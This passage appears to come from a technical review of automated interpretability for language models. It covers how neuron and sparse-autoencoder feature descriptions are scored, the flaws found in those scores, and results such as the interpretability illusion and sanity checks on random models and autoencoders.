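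Because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Oikarinen and Weng confirmed that the two scores are related in ResNet-50, an image network, but found that ablation scores rose roughly with the square of the correlation. Their best method averaged 0.38 on correlation and only 0.07 on ablation. Activations simulated from a description can apparently correlate fairly well with a neuron's real activations and still be a poor replacement for them.

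One study measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations by setting each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and recording the change in the network's accuracy and loss on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. If language models are similar, a score based mostly on excerpts that strongly activate a neuron covers a small part of its effect.

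Even a perfect ablation score would not reveal what the neuron's firing does, only that the description predicts it accurately enough. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed intervention scoring for descriptions of effects. The target model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature artificially active. A scorer model then estimates how probable the description is, given each text:

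intervention score = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

One feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, although its inputs had no simple description and its detection score was 0.6. Features like this explain why intervention scores were, if anything, slightly higher for features with low fuzzing scores. Intervention scores can be compared fairly only when the interventions are equally strong, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. Intervention scores don't measure how well a description predicts when the feature fires in normal use.

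### Sanity checks on the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost all the scores based on activations have the same form. One list records the neuron's activation on each test input, a second records whether the description applies to that input, and a formula compares the two. This let them test the formulas separately from the models that fill in the lists.

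Researchers tested scoring formulas by damaging correct labels in two ways, each of which should lower the score. In the Missing Labels test, they deleted about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. In the Extra Labels test, they added false positive labels until the total number of positives about doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. A formula passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases. They used real neurons from image and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

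Only five of 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, and AUPRC, a metric related to AUC and designed for rare events. The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of activating inputs that fit the description) | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision (share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
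| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, inputs chosen uniformly | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall can't detect extra labels because it is calculated only from the inputs that activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that most studies with human raters measure only recall, by showing people a neuron's strongest inputs and asking whether the description fits.

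Correlation does very well when the test inputs are a uniform sample. It fails the Extra Labels test when 25 inputs come from the top 0.2% and 25 are random, for the same reason that "country names" scored 0.99 once France and Peru were gone. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found that OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions predicted poorly when a neuron fires.

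Balanced accuracy and AUC also fail, which is a problem for the tests that take less compute. They fail because the features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, and its description fits those excerpts and as many others. About one in 1,000 of the non-activating excerpts then fits the description. A test with 100 randomly chosen non-activating excerpts has a 90% chance of including none that fit, in which case the broad description gets the same score as the correct one. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the Extra Labels test.

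More random excerpts would help, but looking for near misses takes less work. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. suggest taking near misses from text that activates features with similar directions. Earlier work of this kind found that many descriptions did not distinguish a feature from its nearest neighbours.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the Extra Labels test with genuine broader categories, which are more like real mistakes than random labels are. They also tested the scoring methods on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron against every candidate description and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation averaged 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66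 with top-and-random sampling. Some of this gap may come from having only 50 inputs, which makes any correlation noisy.

### How much a score depends on chance

A sound scoring formula can still give the same feature a different score each time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score under one version of the procedure does not help predict its score under another.

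With a new random set of activating excerpts, the value for simulation was slightly below zero in both models. For detection it was 0.18 and 0.07, and for fuzzing 0.35 and 0.16. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw were hardly more likely than any others to be among the best ten on another. Each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, so rare features had few excerpts, and a larger corpus might give steadier results. Averages over many features were much more stable than scores for single features. For example, average detection scores in Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, one of them computer code.

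Rewording the description without changing its meaning had little effect on simulation (0.86 and 0.93) or detection (0.82 and 0.93), but a large effect on fuzzing (0.24 and 0.27). This weakness is surprising because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the earlier comparison, and it is a reason not to use fuzzing alone.

These results matter most for comparisons between sparse autoencoders, which researchers often base on such scores. The choice of autoencoder accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores in Pythia, while the random draw accounted for 59%. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids noise from the explainer by not using descriptions. In one of its tests, a model sees excerpts that activate a feature, mixed with one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't. This can show whether the feature has a recognisable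 pattern, but not whether a particular description of it is right.

### Scores without reading the description

Chen mainly asked whether one could get a good score without reading the description. To test this, Chen wrote simple rules based only on how the test was put together, not on the description or the meaning of the text. Three of the four public test datasets that Chen examined contained cues that such rules could use.

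The clearest case is the fuzzing data on Neuronpedia. In excerpts that activate a feature, the program marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In non-activating excerpts, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating excerpt, counting even weak activations and rounding up. The non-activating excerpts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. For one GPT-2 feature, every activating excerpt had one mark and every non-activating excerpt had two, so counting the marks gave 25 correct answers out of 25.

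On 500 GPT-2 features, a rule given the number of marks in the wrong answers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. On 500 new features, a rule that inferred the number from the unlabelled excerpts scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On a much smaller set of Gemma features, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running the published code.

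The same GPT-2 excerpts have a flaw that affects simulation. They are 17 tokens long, and the program cuts them so that the strongest activation is in the middle. The peak is on the ninth token in 91% of the activating excerpts. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732, which would look like an excellent score for a description. Chen also trained a small model to predict activations on such excerpts. Without any description, it scored 0.438 on new features, 83% of its score with descriptions.

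In OpenAI's top-and-random data, the clue is which passage a token belongs to. A simulator can get credit for knowing which passages activate the neuron, even if it has no idea which words do. Chen separates the two kinds of credit:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that gave every token its passage's true average would score exactly η. For 400 GPT-2 neurons, η averaged 0.288, while the score for GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. A simulator doesn't have the true averages in advance, so η is the highest score it could get by predicting only passage averages, and the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4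 got its score that way. But since that method could also produce such a score, the overall score can't show whether a description identifies the right words.

Language models do not necessarily exploit these flaws. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing excerpts so that right and wrong answers had the same pattern of marks. The rules' scores fell to 0.49 and 0.50, as expected, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. On the original excerpts, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating excerpt when its middle token was unmarked. Llama was only 4 points less likely, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini may have responded to the position of the marks, though excerpts with an unusual peak may also be harder to judge. Neither model seems to have used the number of marks.

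Chen concludes that the level of a score on this data is weak evidence of how good the description is, but does not claim that published rankings are wrong. The evidence on rankings is limited. One scorer ranked 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on new passages cut at random positions, with a rank correlation of 0.73. However, when Chen planted a position clue in half of 43 features, the statistical test for distorted rankings failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

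Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score next to every description's score, and checking that scores fall sharply when the descriptions are shuffled among the features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, passed this check on the new passages, with an average correlation of 0.331 for the right descriptions and 0.013 for shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. In a separate test, Jev scored 0.084 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones, while centring the peak made almost no difference.

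## How well descriptions of single neurons hold up

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions of GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI released in May 2023 scored at least 0.8. A later count was about 1,700, or one neuron in 180. The vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to describe many that the researchers found interesting.

Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, even though half of the test text came from the passages that activate each neuron most. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger target models. People also wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

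OpenAI named several limits of the method. Some neurons have more than one meaning, and others may represent a single concept for which people have no word. The descriptions also don't cover what a neuron does to the output, and they record a correlation without explaining what produces it.

### Testing the best descriptions

Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined the highest-scoring of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every input the description covers and on nothing else, and they built two sets of test sentences for each neuron.

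For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit a neuron's description and wrote a sentence around each. The neurons fired on 64% of these on average. For the other set, the researchers searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50% of them fit the description. One neuron described as "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a violet and pink sky and in one about a woman opening a bakery, but not on "magenta".

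The two figures combine into an average F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so OpenAI's descriptions contain information about their neurons. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, so a description that covers only the strong activations is marked down for missing the weak ones.

Neurons' simulation scores did not predict their F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1 and so had little room to vary. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the random excerpts in OpenAI's test, which seldom reveal that a description is too broad. If a neuron fires only on "2000", the description "year 2000 and 2001" will almost always get a high score, because OpenAI used only five random excerpts per neuron and they will hardly ever contain "2001". In Huang and colleagues'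 own test, half of the sentences for this description would contain "2001".

The researchers also read 100 of the descriptions that had missed some activating inputs. In at least six cases, the neuron fired on the opposite of what the description covers. A neuron with the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "major", "significant" and "enormous". Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on days only when they followed "on", and also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Better short descriptions probably exist for both neurons. More often, though, the neuron fired on a coherent set of inputs unrelated to the description.

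Some errors depend on how the reader interprets the description. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. A description that ends "specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their tests, but they doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for technical decisions and suggest using something like a programming language instead. That would remove the ambiguity, but it would also lose much of the benefit of describing neurons in plain language.

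Their other experiment tested whether neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers ran the same prompt with the year 2000, copied the activations of chosen neurons from that run into the first one, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001, as it should if those neurons carry the year. They built 12 tasks of this kind, each with 256 pairs of prompts, for six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions.

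Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as the same number of random neurons. Only descriptions about numbers did better than random selection. Neurons chosen because their activations matched the concept did far better on every task, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the layer does carry these concepts, but the descriptions are a poor way to find the neurons that carry them.

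The experiment provides less evidence about any one neuron. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, whatever its description, so even a correct description might have failed. Two neurons that both respond to numbers may also differ in function, with one detecting a number and the other comparing two. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results for Llama support the same conclusion, since descriptions based on excerpts predicted a neuron's effect on the model's output hardly better than guessing did.

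### Why the strongest examples mislead

Two years before OpenAI's project, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described a problem with inferring a unit's meaning from the examples that activate it most strongly. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers took one of these numbers, which they call neuron 221, and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

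The questions from the website Quora that most activated the neuron all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, such as a Battle of Britain pilot ramming a German bomber. The top sentences from a collection of novels had characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these corpora would have described the neuron clearly and confidently, but the description would have been different for each corpus.

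To find out how common this is, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences without explaining how they had chosen each set. Two people looked at every set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples for one of the 768 numbers | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

The researchers picked 25 of the 768 numbers at random for this test, and these showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four corpora. Random directions looked just as meaningful as individual numbers, so a clear pattern among the examples that activate a unit most strongly is weak evidence that the unit is special.

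Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another, even if the direction means nothing. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in another corpus come from a different neighbourhood. People's readiness to see patterns also contributes. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

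Some directions are meaningful. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. In a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and number, compared with 1.7% by chance. But this held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of these trends depend on the corpus.

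These results may exaggerate the problem for neurons in the sense used here. The 768 numbers are the model's final output vector, which resembles the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect its individual entries to be special. By rotating the activations of an image network, Bau and colleagues showed that real neurons can be much more meaningful than random directions. Either way, a simple remedy is to check each description on a corpus other than the one used to produce it.

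A description can also depend on how strongly the neuron fires. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, using text excerpts from different parts of each neuron's activation range. PRISM sorts each neuron's excerpts into five groups by content, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group. Gemini then writes ten new texts from each description. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so chance level is 0.5.

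When the excerpts came from the top quarter of the range, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. For the three lower quarters, that average was between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with a score of 0.68 for descriptions of randomly grouped sentences. The test itself accounts for part of this drop, since text that resembles weakly activating excerpts should activate the neuron weakly. Still, excerpts from the bottom of the range were almost useless to the explainer.

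### Descriptions with several meanings

PRISM gives a neuron several descriptions because it may respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but the PRISM descriptions of it include quantities and periods of time, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. This table gives the average scores for 60 neurons in each of two models.

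| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Earlier method, one description per neuron | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The earlier method is OpenAI's for GPT-2 and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined descriptions for Llama. Comparing the best of PRISM's five descriptions with a single description gives PRISM an unfair advantage. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of them still scored 0.65, slightly more than OpenAI's real ones. The average is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2, PRISM's five descriptions are on average as good as OpenAI's single one, which suggests that they cover additional meanings. In Llama, the average description is hardly better than a guess.

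PRISM always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with one meaning. It measures how similar the five are to each other to distinguish these neurons from those with several meanings. One of the researchers labelled the groups for six units without seeing the model's answers. The resulting judgements of each unit's number of meanings agreed well with PRISM's, but six units is a very small sample. PRISM also averages a neuron's activation over passages of up to 512 tokens, which probably suits neurons that respond to a subject better than neurons that respond to a single word.

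NeuronScope, the system that found about five meanings per neuron in Llama, doesn't fix the number in advance, but the meanings it finds sometimes overlap. For one Llama neuron, an explainer that wrote a single description gave the names of American towns, such as Corvallis and Stillwater, mostly with a university nearby. Liu and colleagues list three meanings for the same neuron: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea. NeuronScope groups the explainer's guesses rather than the excerpts, so some of the meanings it counts may only be different wordings of the same pattern.

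Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for the meanings in the neuron's weights, without running any text through the model. They start, much as in VocabProj, by turning a neuron's weights w into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In neurons that other researchers had already linked to one clear concept, a few tokens usually stand far above or below the rest. A statistic called kurtosis measures how strongly they stand out. The method, ROTATE, searches for a vector v of the same length as w that gives the highest value of

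λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + cos(v, w)

The first term favours a vector with a few outstanding tokens. The second is largest when v and w point the same way, so it keeps the result close to the original neuron. The constant λ sets the balance. ROTATE then hides the outstanding tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. The explainer describes each vector using its outstanding tokens and some matching excerpts, and another step merges these descriptions into one for the neuron.

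Removing one of these vectors from a neuron's weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the excerpts that best matched the vector, and hardly changed it on the others. Part of this result is expected given how the researchers matched excerpts to vectors, but it still suggests that the neuron's different meanings are separable. A judge model choosing among five descriptions, four of them from other neurons, picked the matching one for 49% to 60% of the excerpts, compared with 20% by chance.

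Avrahamy and colleagues also compared their descriptions of 150 Llama neurons with Transluce's, which are based only on the strongest excerpts. A judge model was given an activating excerpt and picked the description that explained it better. ROTATE's advantage was largest on the excerpts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. So descriptions based on the strongest excerpts fit less well even a short way down the ranking. But every excerpt activated the neuron, so the test couldn't show whether a description was too broad, which is a likely fault in a description merged from dozens of parts.

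### Where the low scores come from

A low score can mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the scoring method underrated a good description, or that no short description fits the neuron's activations.

In 2023 it was reasonable to attribute low scores to the explainer, because people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Since then, Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions have done slightly better than a careful person's. But the person's descriptions still scored only 0.34 on average with an untrained simulator. If a person who can study the excerpts and test different wordings does no better than that, much of the problem must have another cause.

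The NeuronScope results give a rough idea of how far scores can rise when explanations improve. Repeated revisions by Liu and colleagues closed 7% to 10% of the distance to a perfect score in Llama, depending on the layer, and 16% to 21% in Gemma and Qwen. The final average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, even though each of a neuron's meanings had its own description. The study used the neurons that fire most often, which may be harder to explain than most. Its explainer, GPT-4o, is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current one might close more of the gap.

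Scoring accounts for some of the rest. OpenAI found that its simulators predicted activations less well than people could. Chen gave OpenAI's descriptions of 400 neurons to Jev, the newer model that chooses between fixed answers, and the average score rose from GPT-4's 0.160 to 0.197. Jev's average was only 0.017 when the descriptions were shuffled among the neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, and GPT-4 had not used all of it. But about three quarters of the improvement came from telling strongly activating passages from weakly activating ones, and only a quarter from picking the right words within a passage. Chen did not try a current large language model as the simulator, so a bigger improvement is possible.

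The simulator mattered much more in Choi and colleagues' comparison, where replacing the specially trained simulator with the untrained one lowered the average score of the automatic descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with the descriptions, because a trained simulator can learn how neurons typically behave and score well on almost any text. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that all had excellent scores and found that they left out half of what activated the neurons.

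The strongest evidence that neurons are the main problem comes from experiments that replaced or altered the neurons and kept the rest of the method, since a weak explainer or a poor simulator would have held down these scores too. When OpenAI searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht, although a search that aims for high scores will naturally find them. Scores also rose when OpenAI trained models with a different activation function, the function that turns a neuron's total input into its activation.

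Giving a neuron several descriptions can help when it has several familiar meanings, but not when it tracks something people have no concept for. OpenAI raised the possibility of such neurons in 2023, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still describes these unfamiliar concepts as underexplored.

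## Describing directions and sparse features instead of neurons

Like a neuron, a direction gives one number per token, so OpenAI's explainer and simulator can describe and score it without changes. Choosing the direction's list of weights, d, is the hard part because a layer has a few thousand neurons but infinitely many directions.

### Searching for a direction that is easy to describe

Leo Gao had the idea of using the score to choose the direction, and ran the experiments for Bills and colleagues. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 describes it, and the simulator predicts its activations from the description. The program then holds these predictions fixed and changes the weights in d so that the true activations correlate better with them. The new direction has somewhat different top excerpts, so GPT-4 describes it again, and the cycle repeats.

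This works because the correlation depends smoothly on d once the predictions are fixed, so the program can calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the score. Suppose the description is "colour words" but the direction also fires on flower names. The simulator will predict zero for "tulip", and the program will reduce the weights of neurons that fire on flowers but not on colours.

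This search raised the average score in layer 10 of GPT-2 to 0.718, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. The layer therefore contains directions that fit a short description well, though the search gives no evidence that the model uses them. Two searches can also end at the same direction, and the directions found need not add up to the activation vector on any particular token.

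### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder starts from that last requirement. It learns a whole set of directions at once, and the training rewards them for rebuilding activation vectors, not for being easy to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the result as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this token. There are usually many more features than numbers in x, but nearly all of them have a strength of zero on any one token. The autoencoder computes each strength much as a neuron computes its activation:

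fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ. If cᵢ is negative, weak matches also become zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train their autoencoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. The constant α sets the balance between them.

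In the two-neuron layer from the start of this report, the reading (0.7, 0.7) could be concept C at full strength, or A and B together at 0.7 each. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 1.4α for A and B and only α for C, so training favours C. The weights can also separate A alone from C. With wᵢ = (1, −1), feature A gets a strength of 0.7 for the reading (0.7, 0) and zero for (0.7, 0.7). However, if A and B did occur together on some token, this autoencoder would wrongly represent them as C.

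The explainer labels a feature the same way it labels a neuron, by reading excerpts on which the feature fires. These are the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list for an early layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The order is arbitrary, so these five were not chosen for being impressive.

| GPT-4's description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
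| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

### Features compared with neurons

One of the first comparisons, the 2023 forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that sparse features scored higher than neurons and random directions in a neuron layer of Pythia-70M. One feature scored 0.38 with the description "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", although it also fired on "£" and "€". A description that included other currency symbols would probably have scored higher, so the low score was partly due to the explainer.

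In the residual stream, features at first seemed no better than the stream's individual numbers. This was because scoring on top-and-random text rewards descriptions that pick out the right passages. Some of the stream's numbers stay high throughout a passage full of figures, so a description like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" scored well. When the strongest excerpts and the random ones were scored separately, features scored higher on both.

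Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison with 150 units of each kind. Features in the residual stream of Pythia-70M were far easier to describe than the stream's individual dimensions, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the final one. Features in later layers may be more complex, and may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the explainer did not see.

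We can learn little about neurons from these residual-stream results, because the stream's individual numbers have no special role. Bricken and colleagues made a more relevant comparison between features and neurons, using a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors and mostly studied a set of 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which was which, using excerpts from the whole range of activation. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and anything rated above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

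Claude also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons. In another test, it read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether that feature or neuron makes a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is stronger evidence than the activation scores, because the autoencoder's training used no information about the model's output.

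### Describing millions of features

Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny model, and larger models need far more features. Paulo and colleagues described millions of features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, taken from autoencoders with up to 262,000 features per layer. To describe each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B.

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving comes from cheaper scoring. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing a million descriptions costs $3,400. Scoring them by simulation would add $96,000, while scoring them by either detection or fuzzing (the yes-or-no tests described earlier) adds $2,540.

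Paulo and colleagues found that features scored significantly higher than neurons. Neurons scored better when only the most active ones on each token were counted, which makes them fire as rarely as features do, but they still scored lower than features. Larger sets of features also scored higher than smaller ones. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not much better than Llama's, and both were about as good as a person's.

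The averages don't reflect some weaknesses. In Gemma's sets of 131,000 features, 15% of features never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, so the explainer had nothing to describe. With a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired. The short excerpts also can't show patterns that depend on longer passages. When EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences from each of 300 descriptions, for many descriptions none of the sentences activated the feature. Either the model wrote poor sentences or the descriptions left out an essential part of the context.

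Inconsistent wording also makes it hard to compare thousands of descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free sentences with a structured language for describing features. These descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent. The researchers could also use the descriptions' structure to measure how the complexity of features changes from layer to layer.

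### Good descriptions of an untrained model

The most serious objection to these scores is that features can score well even when the target model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested a version of this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

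In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder with fuzzing. Features from the random copies scored lower than those from the trained models at the smallest sizes, but the scores were similar at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

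That last result suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "span", and the description "the word 'span'" will be correct. The scores correctly measure how predictable a feature is, but a feature can be predictable without reflecting anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's concepts, and a feature that fires on many different words with a shared meaning is much better evidence.

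Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the directions dᵢ at random values in one version and the weights wᵢ in another. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Descriptions of features from autoencoders with random parts scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted changes to the model's answers, the autoencoders with random parts scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

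The third version is only partly random, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. An autoencoder with random directions can still learn when each feature should fire. But when the weights wᵢ are random, the feature responds to a random direction, and training can only adjust its threshold. It is hard to credit the autoencoder for good descriptions of such features. Random directions often look meaningful anyway, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

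### Missing features and splitting features

Even a well-trained autoencoder misses much of what a model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs in the training text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably need an autoencoder with about a billion features.

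Korznikov and colleagues measured the gaps directly by making artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for 71% of the variance in the vectors because they had found the most common directions. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the vectors had only 100 dimensions, so random directions overlapped much more than they would in a real model. It still shows that an autoencoder can rebuild vectors fairly well without finding most of the directions used to make them.

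A combination of other features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "New York City" could appear in the reconstruction as a combination of "large non-capital city" and "in New York State". The city would then have no description of its own, and a reader would have to infer it from the other two.

Larger sets fill some gaps, but they also split existing features. Bricken and colleagues traced this splitting using base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Their set of 512 features had one for base64, and their set of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text. The set of 16,384 had many more base64 features, and one of the larger sets had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the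 word "the" in different contexts.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small set of learned features summarises each cluster while a large set separates its members. If so, the exact number of learned features matters little, and a small set may be easier to use. But what counts as one unit then depends on the size of the autoencoder. Splitting also makes near misses more important in scoring, because the explanation "base64 strings" would fit all three features in the middle set but is too broad for each of them.

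Some features are not specific enough even in a large set. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found one in Gemma-2 that "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" explained about equally well, and further revisions did not show which explanation was better. Their system classified the feature as polysemantic, although autoencoders were supposed to separate unrelated meanings into different features.

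### Names, triggers and effects

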